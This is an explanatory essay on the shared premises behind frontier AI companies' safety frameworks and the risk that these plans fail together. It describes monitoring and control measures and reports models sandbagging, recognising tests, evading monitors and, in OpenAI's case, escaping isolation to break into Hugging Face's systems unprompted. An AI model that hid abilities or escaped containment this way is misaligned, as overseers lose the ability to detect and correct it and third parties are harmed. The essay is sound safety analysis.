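# Shared premises in AI companies' safety plans and the risk that the plans fail together

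## What are the companies' safety plans, and what would it mean for them to fail together?

A *frontier developer* is a company that builds AI systems at or near the highest level of capability anyone has reached. The best known are Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. All three accept that advanced models could contribute to a catastrophe, and each has published a plan to prevent one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, counts a harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

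A developer's *safety plan* is everything it has published on this subject. Part of the plan is a *safety framework*, a policy document that lists the capabilities to test for and the steps the company must take when a model has them. The rest is technical strategy for making a model safe in the first place.

### The three frameworks

METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, first proposed the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first example that September. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, twelve developers had one by 2025, and nine of the twelve policies, including those of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, contained explicit capability thresholds.

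| Developer | Framework | First version | Current version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 19 September 2023 | 3.4, effective 8 July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | 2, dated 15 April 2025; revision announced August 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 17 May 2024 | 3.1, dated 17 April 2026 |

Anthropic revises its safety plan most often. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is in its ninth version, and five of the nine date from 2026. The largest change came in February 2026. Until then, Anthropic had promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Now it separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise unconditionally to follow the industry recommendations by itself. Google DeepMind has issued four versions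 of its plan, all listed in *Our approach to safety*.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the oldest of the three documents now in use, and the company has said that it needs replacing. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) dates most of the framework's contents to 2023. OpenAI has published other documents since, including one in May 2026 on how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. That document still describes the framework as the foundation of the company's approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

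### The cycle, with biological weapons as the example

The frameworks use different terms but all follow much the same procedure. The company names a threat, sets a threshold, tests the model, adds safeguards, and decides whether to proceed.

OpenAI uses five criteria to decide which threats to track closely. The capability must be measurable and have a plausible causal path to the harm. The harm must be severe, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of about 2021. Biological weapons meet all five criteria. Many people who might want to start an epidemic lack the knowledge and laboratory skill, a capable model could supply some of both, and nobody can recall a pathogen once it spreads.

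The developer then sets a *capability threshold*, a level of ability at which it must have stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two for biology. A model reaches "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get from the tools of 2021. It reaches "Critical" if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent, or if it can run the whole engineering and synthesis process through connected equipment with no human involved. Anthropic has two similar thresholds. The lower one concerns people with something like an undergraduate science degree, and the higher one a well-funded team that could use a model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds, to produce a weapon with consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

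The next step is *evaluation*, a structured test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. Google runs "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold set below the dangerous level, so that a model should not reach that level unnoticed between full assessments (*Frontier Safety Framework*, 2026). Google calls this margin a safety buffer, and it may test more often if progress speeds up. A low score is reassuring only if the testers got the model to do its best, because a determined user may find better prompts or attach better tools. Google therefore tries to test models with the extra software and computing power that such users would have. This is easy to get wrong. In a 2024 review of its policy's first year, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts,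 but it judged the resulting risk to be low (Anthropic, 2026).

If the model is at or near the threshold, the developer adds safeguards. Some protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the company's restrictions. Others restrict what users can get from the product. Anthropic's 2024 design for the second kind had four layers: controls on who gets which level of access, classifiers (smaller AI models that screen requests and answers), slower and more thorough monitoring afterwards, and a rapid response when somebody finds a way around the other layers. Anthropic also built an automated system to test its biological-weapons classifiers by attacking them, and compared the results with those of outside hackers, whom it had paid for successful attacks between April and September 2026. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety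 Roadmap Updates* reported in October that the company had met its goal of matching or beating the outsiders.

At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the people who make the final judgement about risk work for the company that wants to release the model or sit on its board. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees them. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI may not deploy a model at the High threshold in biology until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the Critical threshold, it must halt further development until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide, but they need the approval of the board and a separate body of trustees if their case relies heavily on the risks that other companies'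 models already pose. Google asks whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable, and concedes that the answer will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

OpenAI went through this cycle in public in the summer of 2026, over cyberattacks rather than biology. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule out Astra, a model then in development, reaching the Critical threshold. At that level a model can, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and continued the rest under monitoring. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in one kind of training for OpenAI's latest models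 and announced that the company would revise the framework. By then a different unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was OpenAI's first model at the Critical level.

The threshold served as a warning here, because OpenAI had written it down in advance and it changed what the company did. OpenAI was less prepared to respond. The 2025 framework specified no safeguards for the Critical level, only an instruction to stop until there were some, so OpenAI had to work out much of its response when it already had the model.

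A company can also stop without a threshold requiring it. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Since April its policy has explicitly allowed it to pause whenever it thinks fit.

### When to act, and how to make a model safe

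A developer could follow its framework exactly and still have no safeguard that works, because the framework specifies only when staff need one. The technical strategy has to address whether an adequate safeguard exists.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* is a short example of such a strategy, and Google DeepMind published a much longer one as a technical paper in 2025. OpenAI trains its models to adhere to core safety values, handle conflicting instructions and withstand attempts to trick them. It monitors the models after release and uses what it learns to make the next one safer. It also looks for methods that improve as models become more capable, which in practice means using AI to help make AI safe. OpenAI believes this can work even for systems far more intelligent than people, but says "it's not yet proven".

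Much of this work concerns *misalignment*, in which a model pursues aims or behaves in ways its developer did not intend. This differs from the biological example, in which a person misuses a model that follows instructions. In a mild form of misalignment, a model finds a way to score well in training without doing the task. In a severe form, a model would deceive the people overseeing it or sabotage the training of its successor. Misalignment is harder to guard against than misuse in one important respect, because a model can refuse to help a would-be poisoner, but a misaligned model may work against the safeguards, including the tests meant to detect misalignment.

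Any argument that a model is safe therefore rests on claims about the model, some of which matter more than others. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, numbers its claims, which makes the argument's structure unusually easy to see. One claim is that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has failed to notice. A later claim is that if they did, other measures would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. So if the earlier claim were false, Anthropic could still rely on the later one, though it offers less assurance.

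An *essential premise* is a claim that, if false, leaves the plan with no working safeguard against the harm in question. Such premises are hard to spot in a list because one false assumption can undermine several entries at once. For example, Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If they do, and they behave better when they notice, the evidence that the models are well aligned becomes weaker, and the evidence that monitoring would catch misaligned models might too.

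### Pumps, alarms and power lines

Because any single safeguard may fail, developers use *defence in depth*, arranging several safeguards so that harm requires all of them to fail. Other dangerous industries have long used this principle. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's version, which Ee, O'Brien and colleagues quote in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2023), is that "no single layer, no matter how robust, is exclusively relied upon". OpenAI cites aerospace and nuclear power as its models. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) applies the principle from research through to public release, starting with sealed-off computing environments and adding alignment tests, close monitoring and protections against misuse.

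How much protection the layers give depends on why each would fail. Suppose a homeowner whose cellar floods in heavy rain installs an electric pump and, in case the pump breaks, an electric alarm to wake the family. The devices come from different makers, and both work when the owner tests each one on a dry afternoon. Then a storm brings down the power line, so the pump stops and the alarm doesn't sound as the water rises.

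Loss of power is a *failure condition* for the pump, meaning a circumstance in which it has a real chance of not working. (Some researchers call this a "failure mode".) It is also a failure condition for the alarm, and the result was a *correlated failure*, in which safeguards fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. If each device failed in one storm out of ten for unrelated reasons, both would fail in about one storm out of a hundred, but if a power outage caused every failure, both would fail in one out of ten. The owner's tests could not have revealed this, because the power was on during both tests.

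Safeguards within one company can fail together, because a classifier, a monitor and an alignment test may all depend on the same assumption about how models behave. Safety plans at different companies can also fail together. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have different staff, models and documents, but all three rely on evaluations to detect when a model has become dangerous. If evaluations in general cannot do that, all three companies may miss the danger, however carefully each has designed its response.

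Three companies may share a premise because it is true or because it is the best anyone has, so their agreement doesn't prove they are mistaken, and a plan built on a less common premise could easily be worse. Whether failing together is worse than failing separately depends on whether one company's failure is enough to cause the catastrophe. But we can tell little from the number of published plans about how well protected anyone is until somebody has checked what the plans depend on. If several companies rely on the same false claim, all their plans fail if the claim is essential to every one of them, but all may still work if each company has a safeguard that doesn't depend on it.

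## Which premises do all the plans rely on?

Google DeepMind publishes a list of the assumptions behind its technical strategy. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly don't, so readers have to infer their assumptions from their stated plans.

One way to test whether a premise is essential to a plan is to suppose the premise is false, leave the rest of the plan as the company describes it, and look for a step that would still prevent the harm. If there is such a step, and the company would still have a reason to take it, the premise isn't essential.

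### The test applied to Google's framework

Suppose that neither tests nor monitoring can show that a model has become dangerous, and that Google trains a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Google's early warning evaluations find nothing alarming. If a model appears to have reached none of the critical capability levels in Google's framework, Google deems the risk acceptable and may develop the model further and release it. Nobody writes a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe), because Google requires one only for a model that has reached a critical capability level.

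The model would still have some protection, because Google also puts safeguards on models it doesn't consider dangerous. It would probably refuse a crude request for help with a weapon. But Google assesses how well the safeguards hold against a particular threat only after a model has reached a level for that threat. Without that assessment, the ordinary safeguards would be strong enough only by luck. Google also watches for incidents after release, but in this example that monitoring fails too. Detection is therefore an essential premise of Google's plan against biological weapons.

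The result depends on how broad the premise is. If only the pre-release tests failed, monitoring might catch the first attempts at misuse, and Google could restrict the model. From here on, "detection" means tests and monitoring together.

For misalignment, the order of Google's steps strengthens this dependence. A model reaches Google's "stealth and situational awareness" level when it can learn enough about its surroundings, and evade basic oversight well enough, that Google can't rule out a serious loss of human control. Google then starts assessing the risk periodically, which may lead it to monitor the model's written reasoning in high-risk internal uses. A model that hid these abilities during testing could therefore also escape the extra monitoring.

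One of Google's thresholds, for models that speed up AI research, depends less on test scores because Google may also look at the pace of its own research. Google doesn't expect anyone else to put much more effort into this use than it does, so its own experience is good evidence. It would probably notice if a model did badly in tests but made its researchers much faster.

### Google DeepMind's list of assumptions

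In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out background assumptions and what each means for Google DeepMind's work. They see no fundamental barrier that would limit AI to human ability. Because people find it hard to supervise systems more capable than they are, they plan to use AI to help oversee AI. They are very uncertain about timing but find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so they favour safeguards that Google DeepMind can quickly add to its existing training process over methods that might offer stronger theoretical guarantees but may not be ready. They also find it plausible that AI will automate research, including AI research, and that progress will accelerate as a result, with each advance speeding up the next. People would then have little time to notice and fix problems, and AI might have to do more of the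 safety work.

Their remaining assumption is *approximate continuity*, meaning that general capabilities do not jump when computing power and research effort grow gradually. Progress could still be extremely fast in calendar time, because the assumption concerns only the gain in ability for each increase in resources. If it holds, Google DeepMind can try its methods on each generation of models, discover which of its beliefs were wrong, and prepare for the next few steps without planning for arbitrarily capable systems. Shah and colleagues think the company would very likely fail to foresee some major problem if AI went in a single step from today's chatbots to a system that could replace all human economic activity.

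Of these assumptions, only continuity could leave Google DeepMind unprotected if it proved false. If AI stalled at human ability, or research never accelerated, the company would have prepared for dangers that didn't arrive. If powerful AI took longer than expected, the company might have hurried and chosen weaker methods than it had time to develop.

The list also leaves out several things that Google DeepMind needs, such as managers who heed a bad test result.

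### Six premises in three plans

In the table below, "stated" means the company asserts the premise or says it depends on it, and "implied" means some part of the plan makes little sense without it. Several passages come from the 5 May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company's list of safety goals with target dates.

| Premise | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
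| Tests and monitoring can detect danger | Stated. Anthropic considers its "alignment assessment methods and monitoring practices" sufficient to argue that the risk of catastrophic sabotage is very low | Stated. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it "can construct or adopt capability evaluations" for it | Stated. Google says it can "ensure that any significant or severe risk is properly identified" |
| Progress is gradual enough to respond to | Implied. Anthropic expects "to have accomplished most of the goals" by the time AI can automate research | Implied. OpenAI expected "to further update this Preparedness Framework" before any model became Critical | Stated. Shah and colleagues "rely on approximate continuity" |
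| AI systems can do or oversee much of the safety work | Stated. Anthropic aims "to use AI to analyze these records" of its own AI development | Stated. OpenAI expects models "to soon drive most security work" | Stated. Shah and colleagues would use "AI capabilities themselves for oversight" |
| Today's way of training continues and shapes behaviour in new situations | Implied. Anthropic wants models that "consistently behave in line with our Constitution" | Implied. OpenAI may argue that a model "consistently applies human values in novel settings" | Stated. Shah and colleagues prefer safeguards that suit "the current ML pipeline" |
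| The company will act on a warning | Implied. Anthropic leaves "the ultimate determination" to two of its officers | Implied. OpenAI lets its leaders "approve or reject" safety advice | Implied. Google releases a model "only after the appropriate governance function" accepts the risk |
| Other developers behave tolerably | Stated. Anthropic says overall risk "depends on the actions of multiple AI developers, not just one" | Stated. OpenAI says a careless rival could "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk" | Stated. Google says its measures work for society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection" |

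No premise is absent from any of the three plans, but some are much easier to do without than others.

OpenAI builds detection into its choice of which risks to track. One of its five criteria is that a risk must be "measurable", meaning that OpenAI has or can make tests of abilities that closely track the potential for harm. That is reasonable in a framework based on thresholds, because nobody can respond to a threshold they can't measure. But it gives some of the least measurable dangers the weakest treatment. OpenAI puts these in "research categories", along with abilities that do no direct harm but could undermine its safeguards. One research category is sandbagging, in which a model behaves significantly differently in tests than in real conditions. OpenAI suggests either finding a way of testing that overcomes the sandbagging or assuming a conservative upper limit for the model's true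 ability, but both responses work best if somebody has noticed the sandbagging.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its May 2026 document on compliance with new laws, allows for weak tests by treating a result as the least a model can do. OpenAI has also treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. These practices protect it better against an unclear result than against one that is clear but wrong. The framework also has three exploratory tiers for loss of control. In the highest, a model is so stealthy that people monitoring its behaviour and written reasoning can't reliably tell whether it is evading them. A tester could look for this ability by asking a model to get past a monitor, but would learn little if the model deliberately failed.

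Anthropic and Google both assume gradual progress when they schedule their safety work. Google's schedule works only if a model gains less ability between two assessments than its safety buffer allows. Under its 2024 policy, Anthropic repeated its full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective computing power (a measure that also counts improvements in method) or after six months of other improvements. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, with an extra analysis when a model is significantly more capable. Its other goals have calendar dates. In May 2026, Anthropic thought its systems might automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, but its target date for broadly strengthening its security was July 2027.

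A sudden jump in capabilities wouldn't disable every safeguard. If tests before release revealed a model far more dangerous than expected, OpenAI could still halt development, and Anthropic and Google could still decline to release it. Preventing misuse by the public therefore doesn't depend on gradual progress, as long as the tests detect the danger and the company acts. Gradual progress matters more for limiting what a model might do inside the company before anyone has tested it. It also matters after a company halts or withholds a model, because nobody would have built safeguards for a model that dangerous. A company can also run out of time without a sudden jump. OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level, but Astra reached that level before the update.

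The companies increasingly rely on *AI-assisted alignment*, the use of AI systems to research, train, test or oversee other AI systems for safety. In a new monitoring system that OpenAI described in August 2026, small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Staff make the final decision, but mostly about cases that AI systems have selected. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models.

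If those systems proved unreliable, people could review samples of the work themselves. That would be a safeguard as long as they could read enough of it and recognise sabotage. The plans therefore depend more on the premise as models become more capable than their reviewers. In its recommendations to the industry, Anthropic also notes that once AI can automate research, it may do much of the analysis behind a company's risk assessments. Anthropic wants analysts to consider carefully whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence.

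The training premise combines two claims. The first is that developers will keep building models in roughly the present way. Shah and colleagues explicitly limit their approach to large general-purpose models that learn by gradient descent, the standard method of gradually adjusting a model's numbers to reduce its errors. The second is that good behaviour learned in training will carry over to situations that training didn't include. None of the companies can train a model on every situation it will meet, so all three need this to be at least roughly true. If it were false, they would have to rely on containing and monitoring the model.

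Every plan depends on the company's leaders acting on a warning, because the rest of the framework can't help if they ignore it. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 version, calls its new governance section thin and says that Google still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Anthropic shows its unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees and has a process for anonymous complaints. OpenAI has begun to let outside groups, including METR, examine its models and monitoring on site, according to its November 2026 announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These arrangements make it harder to suppress a warning, but they don't allow anyone outside the company to stop a release.

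The law may give governments some of that power. The California statute that METR quotes requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, although the developers write them. The best evidence for the premise is that companies have acted even when it put them at some disadvantage. On 18 August OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, while it gathered more evidence that its models were aligned.

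The premise that other developers will behave well is essential to protecting the public, but not to a company's control of its own models. Even if Anthropic prevented every catastrophe that its own models might cause, a careless rival could still cause one. All three companies say as much, and OpenAI and Anthropic both want governments to help. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) proposes pacing the most advanced development through collective action among developers, combined with government measures to change incentives and make monitoring easier. The companies also have rules for adjusting their own safeguards when a rival is less careful, which could make the premise less true.

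### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Chinese developers

METR's latest edition of *Common Elements*, from December 2025, compares twelve companies' policies on nine points. All twelve promise safeguards on released models, some form of accountability, and updates to the policy. Eleven promise to protect model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, nine say when they would halt a release, and nine say when or how often they will run evaluations. Eight say when they would halt development. Seven say they will try to bring out a model's full abilities when they test it.

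METR counts procedures rather than premises, but its counts show which companies rely on detection without promising the work that would make it reliable. Magic and xAI both have thresholds but are not among the seven companies that promise this work. METR also notes that they rely unusually heavily on numerical benchmarks, which makes the omission more serious.

The passages that METR quotes from the four largest of the other American developers support marks for two of the premises.

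| Developer | Tests and monitoring can detect danger | The company will act on a warning | Gaps in METR's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Implied. It responds when a model "is assessed to have reached" a threshold | Implied. If it can't reduce a critical risk, "we will stop development" | Covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not automated AI research or loss of control |
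| Microsoft | Stated. Its deeper assessment gives "a robust indication of whether a model possesses a tracked capability" | Implied. Test results inform "decisions about appropriate mitigations and deployment" | None of the nine elements |
| Amazon | Implied. Safeguards follow when "evaluations demonstrate" that a model has crossed a threshold | Implied. "The development team will apply appropriate safeguards" | No conditions for halting development |
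| xAI | Implied. It describes "quantitative thresholds, metrics, and procedures" | Implied, but weakly. These are measures that xAI "may utilize" | No conditions for halting development, no promise of full testing effort and no schedule for evaluations |

The four companies probably need the training premise too, since their safeguards include changing how models respond as well as limiting who can use them. METR didn't compare the companies' reliance on AI for safety work. Meta's framework omits misalignment and has no steps against it, so no premise can count as essential to those steps under the test. Meta nonetheless has less protection against misalignment than a company with a fragile plan.

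METR's list includes companies from South Korea, Canada and the United Arab Emirates but none from China, so DeepSeek, Alibaba and the other leading Chinese developers can't be assessed in the same way. Any precautions they take would still depend on the shared premises, because somebody has to notice a danger and act on it. Chinese developers also matter to the American plans. Google says its measures protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection, so its success depends partly on what these companies do.

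### Where the plans really differ

Anthropic's constitution explains what kind of entity Claude should be and which principles it should follow, and OpenAI's Model Spec serves a similar purpose for its models. Users may notice the differences between the two every day, but both companies still need the training premise, because neither document helps in an unfamiliar situation unless training has made the model act on it there.

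Anthropic also uses its constitution as a standard for inspection. Its roadmap included goals to check its training data and its models' behaviour against the constitution, and to test its assessment methods on models it had deliberately misaligned. If those checks work, Anthropic can discover that training has failed. It then relies on detection to make up for poor training, so it uses the two shared premises differently but still depends on both.

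Google and OpenAI disagree about how to handle manipulation. Google has an exploratory threshold for models that can substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025 and handles it through the Model Spec, rules for users, and monitoring. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release suits many of these risks better than testing beforehand. Its plan therefore no longer needs a test that predicts danger for this one kind of harm, but it relies more on monitoring.

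The companies also differ over what to do when they find no sign of danger. Under Google's framework, a model that appears below every threshold may proceed. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Missing evidence would then count against going ahead. OpenAI admits that making these safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation is still an aspiration, and much of their evidence would come from the same kinds of tests.

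OpenAI has reduced its dependence on threshold tests in another way. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, notes that only the cyber category triggers safeguards against misalignment. A model that seemed poor at hacking could therefore avoid them, however untrustworthy it was. Since August 2026, OpenAI has required monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as one called Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. General capability is easier to judge than a hidden talent for hacking, so this monitoring is more likely to be running when OpenAI needs it, though OpenAI still depends on the monitoring to work.

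Google DeepMind's two lines of defence against misalignment do more to remove the premise that training will produce a model that does what its developers intend. The company first tries to train such a model. In case that fails, Shah and colleagues would treat the model like an untrustworthy employee, monitoring it and restricting what it can access. They are also wary of using the monitoring results in training, because the model might learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it. If the second line of defence works, the plan no longer depends on the training premise. OpenAI and Anthropic have similar measures, so all three plans largely share this strength.

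Monitoring, which is part of the second line, still depends on detection and increasingly on AI. Restricting access depends on fewer premises, because a model with no route to a computer can't damage it, even if everyone wrongly believes the model is harmless. But the restriction only works if the model can't get past it, and in the Hugging Face break-in it failed. OpenAI later reported that its models had got past their isolation controls during tests of hacking ability with some safeguards reduced, and that nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. The company has since redesigned those controls so that one compromised component shouldn't be enough to give a model unauthorised internet access.

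## How do the companies' plans influence one another?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind share many premises partly because each company has read the others' plans and openly borrowed from them. When OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it adopted two kinds of internal report, one on what a model can do and one on whether its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic had added a similar pair of reports to its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) six months earlier, and OpenAI noted that its own change "parallels Anthropic's updated RSP". It also credited Meta's framework with helping to shape the five criteria OpenAI uses to choose which risks to track.

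Google cites METR, Anthropic and OpenAI at the start of its 2026 framework, along with guidance from the British government and papers from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. In May 2026 OpenAI said that its approach drew on METR's original proposal. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, say that many of the companies that followed Anthropic modelled their frameworks on its policy. They wrote in a personal capacity on the blog of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

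### How laws and industry bodies fix the template

Governments then built on the companies' frameworks. Williams and Freund describe these frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Two voluntary schemes followed in the autumn of 2026.

| Measure | What it asks of developers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and report regularly on catastrophic risk | In force since January 2026 |
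| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | Write a safety and security framework and report on each model | Voluntary, but a recognised way to comply with the AI Act, which the European Commission has been able to enforce with fines since August 2026 |
| White House accord | Form a safety team, hire an outside auditor, set internal standards and have the board review compliance | Voluntary. Six companies signed in September 2026, and the first deadlines fall on 31 December |
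| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Meet common standards for testing models and reporting incidents | Planned. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch it by early 2027 |

The laws mostly require a company to have a framework and let it decide the details, but they have still made the frameworks more alike. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, yet the separate document it wrote to satisfy California and the EU lists harmful manipulation, which is also in the EU's code, as one of four risks. OpenAI admits in that document that it is "still in the early stages" of working out how to assess the risk. Its list is now more like Google's, probably because regulators wanted manipulation included.

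The White House accord is less demanding. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that it sets a date for hiring auditors but no deadline for them to finish their work. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The Standards Authority could bring the plans even closer together. It began as a proposal by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). It is modelled on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to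 win enough support inside the administration. Nobody has yet specified what enforcement powers the authority would have.

The body that the three companies founded may also certify auditors. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reported that the official in charge of the accord may let the industry set up its own regulator. If he chose this body, it would write the tests and approve the people who check the results. A mistake in the tests could then get past all three companies and their auditors at once.

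### What the agreement is worth as evidence

Suppose a research team would endorse a claim 80% of the time if it were true and 40% of the time if it were false. One endorsement then doubles the odds that the claim is true, so someone who began at even odds should now think it about 67% likely. If three teams investigate separately and all endorse the claim, the odds rise eightfold and the probability is about 89%. But if the second and third teams simply took the claim from the first, their endorsements add nothing and the probability stays at about 67%.

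The companies have done some checking themselves, so their agreement is stronger evidence than it would be if they had only copied one another. OpenAI said in 2025 that a year of work on frameworks, at OpenAI and elsewhere, had given it "greater clarity on how to prioritize and approach categories of risk". It stopped using the labels "low" and "medium" because they had played no part in its decisions. In 2024 Anthropic doubled the interval between its full assessments from three months to six, because it had found that the shorter interval led staff to put frequent testing ahead of good testing. It also gave up a fixed sixfold safety buffer, because the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how big the buffer should be. The companies also reject some of each other's ideas, and the ideas they still share have survived several years of attempts to use them.

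That argument for convergence has merit, but it supports the companies' procedures much better than their premises. Practice can teach staff to carry out a procedure without showing whether the premises behind it are true. For most of the time the companies were learning from one another, their models were too weak to test the important premises, and experience with dangerous models is much more recent. OpenAI acknowledged in the same 2025 document that its confidence had so far come from its "models' own limitations".

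Companies adopted some of the shared premises independently. Any company that writes its own rules has to assume that its managers will follow them, and any company with competitors has to hope that those competitors will act responsibly. Even if three companies arrive at such a premise separately, their agreement isn't evidence that it is true, because each needed the premise before checking it.

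A common template makes the companies' policies easier to compare, even if it proves little. METR could compare twelve companies on nine points because their policies had similar parts, and an auditor who has learned to read one safety framework can read the next. Anthropic asks developers for a "strong argument" that their models are safe but doesn't specify the tests, and it concedes that without common standards, one developer's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's. It would like third parties to decide which arguments are good enough. Auditors and standards bodies would do this on a voluntary basis until governments can.

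However, a template is harder to change once laws and auditors depend on it. Williams and Freund doubt that today's frameworks will remain suitable, and think the industry shouldn't settle on one approach too early.

### When a rival's safeguards affect your own

The companies have also made the strength of their safeguards depend partly on what other companies do. A *marginal risk clause* lets a developer weigh its own risk against what other developers' models already make possible. The reasoning is that if anyone can get help with a weapon from one company's model, a second company prevents little harm by refusing the same request, and its filters will still turn away some honest biologists.

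OpenAI's clause lets it lower the safeguards it requires in an area if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a model at the High or Critical threshold there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk" and announce it. It must also stay more protective than the other developer and share information to show that it does.

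These three conditions are stricter than anything in Google's version, but they don't apply when OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes its ordinary decisions about whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The group considers "the baseline risk from other deployments" in each of those decisions, so a rival's weak safeguards could influence an OpenAI release without OpenAI invoking its clause.

Google treats comparison with other developers' models as a normal part of deciding whether a risk is acceptable. It reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if other public models are similarly capable and "have few mitigations". It doesn't promise to announce when it has relied on this reasoning, or to remain stricter than other developers. Google may also consider its security for model weights adequate if it matches the protection other developers give to similar models.

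Google leaves the comparison with competitors out of one important decision. When it assesses whether safeguards are good enough for a model that could speed up AI research or escape control, it lists only the model's own tendencies and the safeguards' effectiveness as factors. This makes sense because a would-be poisoner can switch to another company's model, but a misaligned model inside Google is no less dangerous because a rival has one too. Google still allows the comparison when it decides how securely to protect the weights of such models.

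Anthropic has had a clause of this kind since 2023, and its scope has grown, according to a footnote in Williams and Freund. The first version covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second, in 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if any other developer passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection.

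Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it separated its own plans from its recommendations to the industry. The safeguards it promises regardless of what other companies do are modest, and include its existing protections against known biological and chemical weapons. It now only recommends security strong enough to stop well-resourced states from stealing a model, though it thinks every developer will probably need this at the higher thresholds. If Anthropic uses marginal risk as part of its justification for going ahead when the risk from the whole industry is high, it must publish what it knows about its competitors, explain how this affected its judgement, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. It also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms.

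Anthropic added three commitments that depend on its competitors. Two of them apply only to "highly capable" models, which means roughly those that could replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
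- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay until it can.
- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a serious effort to match it, though not necessarily by delaying.

Several companies might well reach this level at about the same time, some careful and others not. In that case, neither promise to delay applies. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances too, and it has since held back releases even though neither promise required it to.

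### How one weak safeguard could permit the next

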